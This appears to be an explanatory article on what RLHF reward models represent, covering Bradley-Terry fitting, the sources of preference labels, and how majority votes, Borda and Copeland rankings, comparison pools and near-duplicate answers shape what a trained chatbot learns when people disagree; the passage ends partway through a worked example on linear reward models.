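# What a reward model represents: crowd votes, pooled preferences and individual users

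## How a reward model is trained and whose judgments go into it

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a program that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a number estimating how good people would find that answer. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better, even when they could not have written the better one. In RLHF, people therefore compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

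The method was in use before it was applied to chatbots. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two clips of a program acting in a simulated environment, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an early assistant from Anthropic. Both systems are obsolete, but the method is not. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) sets out the same reward model and training objective, with newer optimisation algorithms. Developers now also use comparisons made by AI models, though Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook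 on RLHF, notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a base model, which here means a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. For each prompt, the developer samples two answers from the base model and records which one a person picks. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having contractors rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Bai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers chat with the model, choosing between two replies at every turn and continuing the conversation from the one they chose.

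The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. To learn from comparisons, it needs some rule connecting scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it in two steps. Give every answer a positive strength p, and assume that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. A little algebra gives

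P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and Bai and colleagues equate a one-point gap in reward-model score with a gap of about 174 Elo points.

For each recorded comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is

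−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the person chose. It is close to zero when the chosen answer's score is much higher than the rejected answer's, and it grows steadily as the chosen answer's score falls further below the other's.

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 of them pick A. The average loss is 0.69 if the model scores the answers equally, 0.58 if it scores A higher by 1, and 0.86 if it scores A higher by 3. The loss rises at a gap of 3 because the model then gives only a 5% chance to a choice that 27 people made. The loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.73, which means a gap of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The fitted gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A.

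Real datasets seldom contain such a count. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, a single contractor labelled most of the comparisons, to limit costs. A reward model can reach a figure like 73% only by generalising across many similar pairs on which people gave different verdicts. Bai and colleagues tested the resulting probabilities by checking how often workers had preferred the higher-scored answer at each size of score gap. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the frequencies followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident. The test covers the range of scores in the comparison data, and Bai and colleagues found serious failures once training pushed a language model towards much higher scores.

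Because the loss contains only differences, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same trained language model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So if a poem scores 4 and an answer to a tax question scores 2, that doesn't mean people like the poem better, because nobody compared the two. Developers often fix a zero point as a convenient convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that answers written by their own labelers averaged zero.

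Training also discards most of the information about how strongly people prefer one reply over another. Bai and colleagues let workers rate the strength of their preference, but then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally. Meta tried to keep some of this information in Llama 2 by adding a loss term that required a wider score gap for a stronger preference, but Lambert reports that Meta removed the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

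### From the score to a trained model

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Maximising the average score alone is a bad idea. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal solution would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Another problem is that the reward model learned from answers the base model tends to give, so its scores become unreliable for answers unlike those.

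Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training then looks for the π that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones; it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. (Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues use the letter β for the reciprocal, so in their papers a large β means a gentle push.)

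This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)).

The new probability of each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by e raised to β times the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the score as the evidence. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it.

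Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely under the base model, and A's score is 1 higher than B's, as in the 73% example. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of people who prefer it. With β = 5, it gives A more than 99% of the time, so the answer that 27 people in 100 preferred appears less than 1% of the time. The result also depends on the base model. If A had been a hundred times rarer than B there, the trained model would give A under 3% of the time at β = 1 and about 60% of the time at β = 5.

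Training only approximates the formula. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the model write answers, scores them, subtracts the penalty, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for r, which expresses the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO still contains an implicit score, which rests on the same assumption about how people choose.

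### Who does the judging

Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data behind most popular chatbots. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI instructed the contractors to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author meant.

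Anthropic's workers in 2022 wrote the requests themselves, and Bai and colleagues largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. In a second task, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies. At one stage, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Paid judgment of this kind is still in use. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks AI companies' policies, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks.

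Users of a product also give judgments, without pay and usually without instructions. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and asked them to choose. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, vote between two answers or declare a tie, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users rate answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while a contractor has to guess. Their ratings may not reach a reward model, since some companies use such data only to compare versions of a model. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, which is a broader category than preference judgments.

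Some preference data comes from forum votes, cast by people who are not thinking about AI training. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset for one of its tasks. Each item in the dataset is a Reddit question with two replies, and the reply with more upvotes is treated as the preferred one. According to the paper's instructions to an AI judge, people often upvote a reply because it is helpful and relevant, or because it is interesting and entertaining. Reddit voters don't have to choose between the two replies, and may upvote both or read only one. A researcher later compares the replies by their vote totals.

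These sources differ in whether a judgment can be traced to a person. Employers can generally trace the judgments of paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth, which required knowing who had labeled what. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. A company can link a click to an account if the user is logged in. A forum's public record shows the vote total but not who voted.

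In the standard recipe, it makes no difference who made a judgment, because the loss doesn't include the annotator's identity. The score r(x,y) depends on the prompt and the answer, so two people who disagree about the same pair of answers push the scores in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared judgment. Ouyang and colleagues said that their labelers disagreed on many examples, and that the result also reflected the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts.

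The 73% could come from 100 people who would each pick A about 73% of the time, or from 73 people who always want A and 27 who always want B. With one label from each person, the two crowds produce the same data on average, so the reward model learns the same gap of 1. In the second crowd, nobody has the mild preference for A that this gap in r describes.

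## Predicting one person's choice and predicting a vote total

Researchers use the phrase "human preference" for at least three different things a reward model might predict. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, they are:

- the choice of a particular person i: p_i = P(person i picks A)
- the choice of a person drawn at random, which is the win rate: w = the average of p_i over the population
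- the result of a vote: M_n = P(more than half of n voters pick A)

In both crowds of 100 at the end of the previous section, w is 0.73. In the crowd with fixed tastes, though, every p_i is 0 or 1, so a model that estimates w perfectly still predicts the wrong choice for 27 people every time. M_n differs from both w and p_i because it also depends on how many people vote.

### How a vote magnifies a small majority

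Suppose that 55% of a population prefer A, and that an odd number n of people, drawn independently, each choose between A and B. The chance that A wins is

M_n = Σ C(n,k) · 0.55^k · 0.45^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With 101 voters, A gets 55.55 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The 50.5 votes that separate defeat from victory lie one standard deviation below that average, so A wins about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters the dividing line lies more than three standard deviations below the average, and A wins more than 99.9% of the time. A's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n.

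A reward model is trained so that the gap between its scores for responses A and B fits the log odds of whatever event its labels record. RLHF at β = 1 then multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by e^gap.

| What each label records | Chance it favours A | Fitted score gap | A's odds multiplied by | A's share if the base model was even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random person's choice | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
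| The majority of 101 voters | 0.84 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 84% |
| The majority of 1,001 voters | over 0.999 | 7 | over 1,000 | over 99.9% |

People's opinions are the same in every row. The reward gap in a vote-trained model measures how predictable the crowd's verdict is, not how strongly anyone cares. A 51–49 split among about 2,500 voters produces the same gap of 1.7 as a 55–45 split among 101. The gap would still be 1.7 if the 55% who prefer A barely cared and the other 45% couldn't stand it.

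If every vote had the same number of voters, a researcher could work backwards from 1.7 to 0.2. But forum threads vary in size. If half the votes had 101 voters and half had 1,001, A would win about 92% of them and the fitted gap would be about 2.5, which is not the correct gap for either size.

Even with labels from individuals, the 55% in the table's first row depends on the base model giving the two answers equal probability. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because longer texts have much lower probabilities. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme result, in which the minority's answer almost disappears.

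The proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the language model's odds of giving each answer match the reward model's odds. In a test on Llama-2-7B, it cut the KL divergence between the two from 2.23 to 1.57. But the language model would also match any distortion in the reward model, and a reward model trained on majorities of 101 votes turns a 55% preference for an answer into 84%.

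### When the majority is probably right

The jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, offers a good argument for this amplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as a result about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct regardless of the vote. The theorem assumes that each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. It then follows that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (keeping the number of voters odd) and approaches 1.

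Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the majority result only if one side led by a single vote and both new voters back the other side. If each voter is independently right with probability p, the correct side leads in a fraction p of these close votes, and the new voters overturn its lead with probability (1−p)². The wrong side leads in the remaining 1−p, and the new voters overturn its lead with probability p². At p = 0.55, the new voters change the result from correct to wrong in 11% of these close votes and from wrong to correct in 14%, so the larger group is right more often.

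Suppose A and B are rival explanations of why a program crashes, and 55% of programmers can spot the right one. A developer wants the language model to repeat the other 45%'s mistake as rarely as possible. The majority vote of 1,001 programmers is then a much better training label than one programmer's opinion, and a score gap of 7 between A and B is closer to what the developer wants than a gap of 0.2.

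When p is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than a single voter. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Secret voting stops people from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading article or learned the same outdated rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a resulting tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Voters' errors look independent only once the analysis holds their shared evidence fixed, and some evidence will lead most people to the wrong answer. In a later version of the theorem that allows for this, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence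 supports the right answer.

Suppose that on 80% of questions each voter is right with probability 0.65, and that on the other 20% a common misconception lowers this to 0.35. A single voter is right 59% of the time. The majority of a huge crowd is right 80% of the time, and adding more voters won't improve on that. On the other 20% of questions, the majority label almost always favours the misconception, and a reward model trained on the majority labels gets no information that these are less reliable than the rest.

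When voters differ in competence, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter alone. If an expert is right 90% of the time and two other people are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time.

### When there is no right answer

The theorem applies only when some fact makes one option correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may simply express desires, in which case there is no such fact. If A is a brisk reply and B a chatty one, the 45% who prefer B are not mistaken. Training on verdicts from crowds of 1,001 still removes the chatty reply almost completely, just as it removed the wrong explanation of the crash.

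It is less obvious that a model should instead give B 45% of the time. If the model can't tell users apart and each user has a fixed taste, always giving A, as the amplified model does, pleases 55% of them. Giving A 55% of the time pleases 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, on average. But the amplified model gives the same 45% of users the reply they don't want every time, whereas a model that predicted each p_i could give everyone the reply they prefer.

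Many prompts call for judgments of both fact and taste. Voters on an answer about a medicine may be rewarding its accuracy or its tone, and the total doesn't show which. A developer who trains on the total therefore can't separate the judgments of fact, where Condorcet's argument can hold, from the judgments of taste.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers can produce the same amplification without a forum. If several annotators compare the same pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the reward model learns M_n instead of w. With five annotators from a population split 55–45, the fitted gap rises from 0.2 to about 0.4. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce labels to majorities.

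With enough annotators per pair, the majority label settles on whichever answer more than half the population prefers. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels then ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise majority contests each answer wins. (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write it as contests won minus contests lost, which gives the same order when there are no ties.)

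The reason lies in the loss. At its minimum, the fitted scores must satisfy, for every answer y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the number of contests y wins,

where the sum runs over all the other answers z, and each pair counts equally. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. If y wins every contest, no finite score is high enough to satisfy the equation, and y's lead keeps growing until the developer stops training or penalises large scores.

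Training on majority labels can produce a different ranking from training on every individual choice. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3–2, while B beats C by 5–0. With majority labels, A comes first with two wins, B has one and C has none. With all fifteen individual choices, B comes first, scoring about 0.3 above A, because it wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and A wins only 6. The rankings differ because majority labels don't record that B's win was unanimous and A's were narrow.

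Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, regard the majority labels as the improvement. Answer A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other answers, and they argue that such an answer should get the top score. They add that most comparisons in practice have only one label, so each has a clear winner, and ordinary RLHF already gives the top score to an answer that wins all its comparisons.

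That guarantee covers the recorded comparisons, but a single annotator's choice is weak evidence of what the majority prefers. In a population split 55–45, it differs from the majority preference 45% of the time. Over many similar pairs, training on single labels produces a reward gap of 0.2, while training on majority labels from large panels produces a much larger gap. The two kinds of label look identical in a dataset.

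Majority labels cause another problem when the reward model is too simple to fit every comparison. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that any such method that uses only majority preferences will sometimes rank an answer below one that everyone likes less. A 5–0 result and a 3–2 result become the same majority label, so the fitting process can't give priority to the unanimous one. Training on individual choices doesn't solve this, because the standard loss can also override unanimous preferences in these models. The researchers construct a variant of the Copeland rule that respects both unanimity and majorities.

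Sometimes the majorities don't form a ranking. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins one contest, so the fitted scores are equal. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) simulated RLHF on a population with cyclic preferences over colours, and the trained model gave the same arbitrary colour every time.

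Results from voting theory also need some care when applied to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election usually has a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank them all. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few answers, and the reward model must score answers that nobody has judged. The Copeland result describes an ideal case with a complete table of contests. RLHF also uses the size of the fitted gap to decide how often the language model gives each answer, whereas a winning candidate takes office whether the gap is 0.2 or 7.

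### Votes on separate answers

So far, each voter has had to choose between A and B, but forum voters don't have to. A label based on forum votes records whether V(A) > V(B), where V is an answer's vote total. It can favour A even if most voters would choose B over A.

Suppose 100 people read both answers. Sixty prefer A but like both, so they upvote both. The other 40 like and upvote only B. B ends with 100 votes and A with 60, although A would win a direct vote by 60 to 40. This happens even if, unlike real forum users, everyone reads everything and ignores the existing scores.

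*VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit replies. In a thread about cutting the sugar in recipes, four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. A label that records only the winner is the same for 15 against 14 as for 101 against 9. If training treats either win as certain, it keeps widening the gap between the two comments' reward scores without limit.

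Their method instead estimates the probability that the first answer is better as (v₁ + 1)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2), where v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts. This gives 0.91 for 101 votes against 9 and 0.52 for 15 against 14, which correspond to score gaps of about 2.3 and 0.06. The reward model then fits something closer to a win rate than to a simple choice of winner. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, an automated evaluator preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model 52% of the time, compared with 42% for standard DPO. With a smaller model, the difference was within the margin of error.

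The formula reduces the amplification, but it treats the 29 votes in the 15–14 pair as 29 separate choices between the two comments. They could equally have come from 14 readers who upvoted both and one who upvoted only the first. In that case, 14 of the 15 readers left no record of which comment they preferred.

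## What a single score measures when people disagree

When people disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every win rate. In the five-person example above, A beat both B and C by 3–2, while B beat C by 5–0, and no three scores give all three results under the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise. Theorists have shown that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the answers in the comparison pool. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

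### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The shortest proof, from Halpern and colleagues, takes one prompt at a time. Let D be the probability distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare, and let P(y ≻ z) be the win rate of y over z, counting an answer against itself as a tie. Then

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

With unlimited data, the training loss becomes

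L(r) = −E_{y,z}[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z both drawn from D.

Now change a single score r(y) slightly, and look at the comparisons between y and some z. When y wins, which happens with probability P, the loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 1. When y loses, it changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting the two cases by P and 1 − P leaves σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P, which is the predicted win rate minus the real one. Averaged over z, this gives

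∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer in the pool, so

Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

For every answer y, the right side is the same function, f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))], evaluated at t = r(y). Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

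This is the equation that produced the Copeland rule in the previous section, with win rates in place of majority wins. If some answer wins every comparison, the loss again has no finite minimum. The usual fix is to add a penalty of (λ/2)·Σ r(y)², where λ is a small positive number. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, an answer's average win rate equals λ·r(y) plus its predicted average win rate. That sum increases with r(y), so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

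Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry (1952) and Lester Ford (1957) independently rediscovered it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the data. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova (2009) with the result in roughly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell then stated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, noting similar work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats it as established.

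The RLHF version covers more than disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, her mood that day, and whether she was told to reward helpfulness or harmlessness. Fitting the reward model averages over all of these in the same way.

RLHF passes the ranking on to the language model, so the answers whose probability rises most relative to the base model are those with the highest Borda scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. In the five-person example, B came first even though A would win a direct vote. Two of the five ranked A last, and nobody ranked B last. Critics of the Borda rule say it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some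 people love and others hate.

### A grant that helps one student in five

*Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates the problem using the example of a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most come from richer families and would rather read about something else. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

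Some invented numbers make the size of the problem clear. Say that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when an answer includes a paragraph on the grant, and 20% gain 10. Compared with the same answer without the paragraph,

- average utility changes by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2
- the win rate is 0.2
- the fitted score gap is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.

The reward model gives a lower score to the answer with the higher average utility. If the base model mentioned the grant half the time, RLHF would reduce this to 20% at β = 1 and to about 0.1% at β = 5. The size of the benefit doesn't affect the fit, so the gap would still be −1.4 if the grant information were worth 1,000 instead of 10 to the students who need it.

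If the students instead rated each answer on a numerical scale, and their ratings equalled their utilities, a least-squares fit would recover the +1.2. That requires everyone to use the scale in the same way, which a developer can't easily check.

No cleverer way of fitting the comparisons can solve this in general. Imagine that answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average utility is +1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so the average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, and a training method that sees only comparisons must treat them identically. The people in this example always pick the answer they value more. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise: for any training method, there is a population of just two kinds of people for which the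 fitted scores are as far from the average utilities as one likes. (How much average utility this can cost, in the worst case, is the subject of work on distortion.)

Average utility and the fitted score can differ when a minority cares a great deal, but also when the majority in every comparison prefers the answer with the higher average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who likes A, and 1 to the rest. Answer C is worth 2 to everybody. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, so each majority favours the answer with the higher average. But B has the highest Borda score, 0.60 compared with 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C, because it beats C by such a wide margin.

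### Percentiles in place of strengths

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that explains what happens to strong feelings. Write u_i(y) for person i's utility from answer y. Let F_i(u) be the share of the comparison pool that she values below u, counting ties as half. Then

Borda(y) = E_i[F_i(u_i(y))].

F_i(u_i(y)) is the percentile rank of answer y in person i's own ordering, meaning the share of the pool that she ranks below it. This share is also the chance that she prefers y to a randomly drawn answer, so the Borda score of y is its average percentile rank across people. Average utility would average u_i(y) instead.

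Percentiles change quickly where answers are bunched together and slowly at the extremes. If a person's utilities follow a normal distribution, raising an answer from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Raising it from three standard deviations to four moves it from the 99.87th to the 99.997th. Both changes increase her utility by the same amount, but the second has almost no effect on the Borda score.

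Something similar can happen to the grant paragraph in a larger pool. A richer student may lose very little by reading it, but if she finds the other answers about equally good, that small loss can drop the answer from the middle of her ranking to the 10th percentile. For a student who needs the grant, the answer can't rise above the 100th percentile, however much it is worth to her. The Borda score is then at most 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.28, well below the 0.5 of an answer that everyone ranks in the middle.

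Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores and average utilities rank answers in the same order if people's deviations from the average utility of each answer are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. The proof also needs a mild condition to ensure that a small advantage changes some choices. If answer A has a higher average utility than answer B, A beats any third answer at least as often as B does, because the deviations for A and B have the same distribution. A also beats B more than half the time.

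The condition is reasonable when people want roughly the same thing and each misjudges individual answers at random. It fails in the grant example, where the paragraph's deviations are −2.2 for 80% of students and +8.8 for the other 20%, while the answer without the paragraph has none. Even when the condition holds, only the order of the scores is reliable, because larger deviations move win rates towards one half and shrink the score gaps without changing the average utilities.

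Giving less weight to extreme feelings can also protect people. Suppose an answer that insults some group has a utility of −1 for the 98% of people who mildly dislike it and +100 for the 2% it delights. Its average utility is +1.02, so a model trained to maximise average utility would produce it, even though it wins only 2% of comparisons with a polite answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and percentile ranks limit how much any one person can contribute. They also remove the advantage of claiming an enormous utility, though an annotator can still gain influence by misreporting her order of preference. But the limit applies equally to serious harm, so an answer that slightly pleases 95% of people and badly hurts the other 5% wins 95% of its comparisons.

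### The choice of comparison pool

A Borda score depends on D, the distribution of answers in the pool, as well as on people's preferences. In the five-person example, the win rates are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for A over C and 1 for B over C. A little arithmetic gives

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.1 − 0.5 · D(C).

B gets the top score if more than 20% of the answers drawn for comparison are C, and A does if fewer than 20% are. The developer can therefore change the winner by sampling C more or less often, even though C isn't a contender and none of the five people has changed their opinion.

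Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this kind of dependence is general. Whenever the fitted model gets some win rate wrong, changing the proportions of the same answers in the pool can lead to different scores. The proof uses the equation above, which requires the model's predicted wins for an answer y, averaged over the pool, to equal y's real wins. Suppose the model is wrong about y against another answer z. If we make z more common in the pool and everything else less common, the error about z counts for more. The errors in the other direction no longer cancel it, so the old scores can't be the best fit to the new pool. If the Bradley-Terry model reproduces every win rate exactly, there are no errors to reweight and the proportions don't matter.

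Developers commonly sample the pool from the base model. An answer's Borda score is then the chance that a random person prefers it to a random answer from the base model, which is a sensible target for training. But training changes the language model's answers, so after a round of RLHF the old pool no longer represents them. Munos and colleagues point out that developers who repeat the process have to learn the reward model again each time. They instead train a model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first to the second. In the ideal case, its predictions don't depend on the pool. Their method, Nash learning, uses this model in place of a reward model.

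### Near-duplicate answers

A pool sampled from a language model often contains many wordings of the same few answers. With one copy each of A, B and C in the pool, B leads A by 0.63 to 0.57. Adding three paraphrases of B that everyone values exactly as much as the original reduces C's share of the pool from a third to a sixth and puts A ahead of B by 0.58 to 0.57.

Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer leaves the other scores almost unchanged and gives the two copies almost the same score. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust. Their remedy gives each answer y a weight w(y), the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the pool. They multiply the loss for a comparison between y and z by w(y)·w(z).

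In one example, each possible answer is a point in a square with sides of length 1. With answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original at (1,1) drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 the original had alone. The new fit ranks answers by a weighted average win rate, and it is robust to approximate clones provided that people's utilities change gradually as an answer changes.

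Procaccia and colleagues then tried both methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When the researchers trained a neural network in the standard way, descriptions of romance got the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the data and trained again, descriptions of art scored highest. With the weighted loss, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average scores.

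The experiment shows that clones can change the ranking of a trained network, not just of an ideal one. It doesn't measure how often that happens, because the researchers designed the data to contain clones and simulated the annotators. They acknowledge that real answers to such a prompt might not fall into such distinct categories. The remedy also needs a measure of distance between texts. The experiment used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers who use the method no longer have to find duplicates but do have to decide when two answers count as close. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" might be close by one measure and far apart by another.

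### A simple model can overrule everyone

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that, because of this constraint, a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank answer B above answer A even when everyone prefers A.

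In a small example, each answer has some number of jokes and useful facts. Everyone likes facts, while 90% of people like jokes and 10% dislike them. Everyone cares ten times as much about a joke as about a fact. People who like jokes rank the answers below A, B, D, C, and people who dislike jokes rank them D, C, B, A. People therefore split 90–10 on every pair except C and D, where everyone prefers D.

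| Answer | Jokes | Facts | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 3.0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The developer fits the score as (a × jokes) + (b × facts), counting each pair equally. In the best fit, a is about 1.3 and b is about −0.1. The model therefore scores facts slightly negatively, and it predicts that D would lose to C by 52 to 48.

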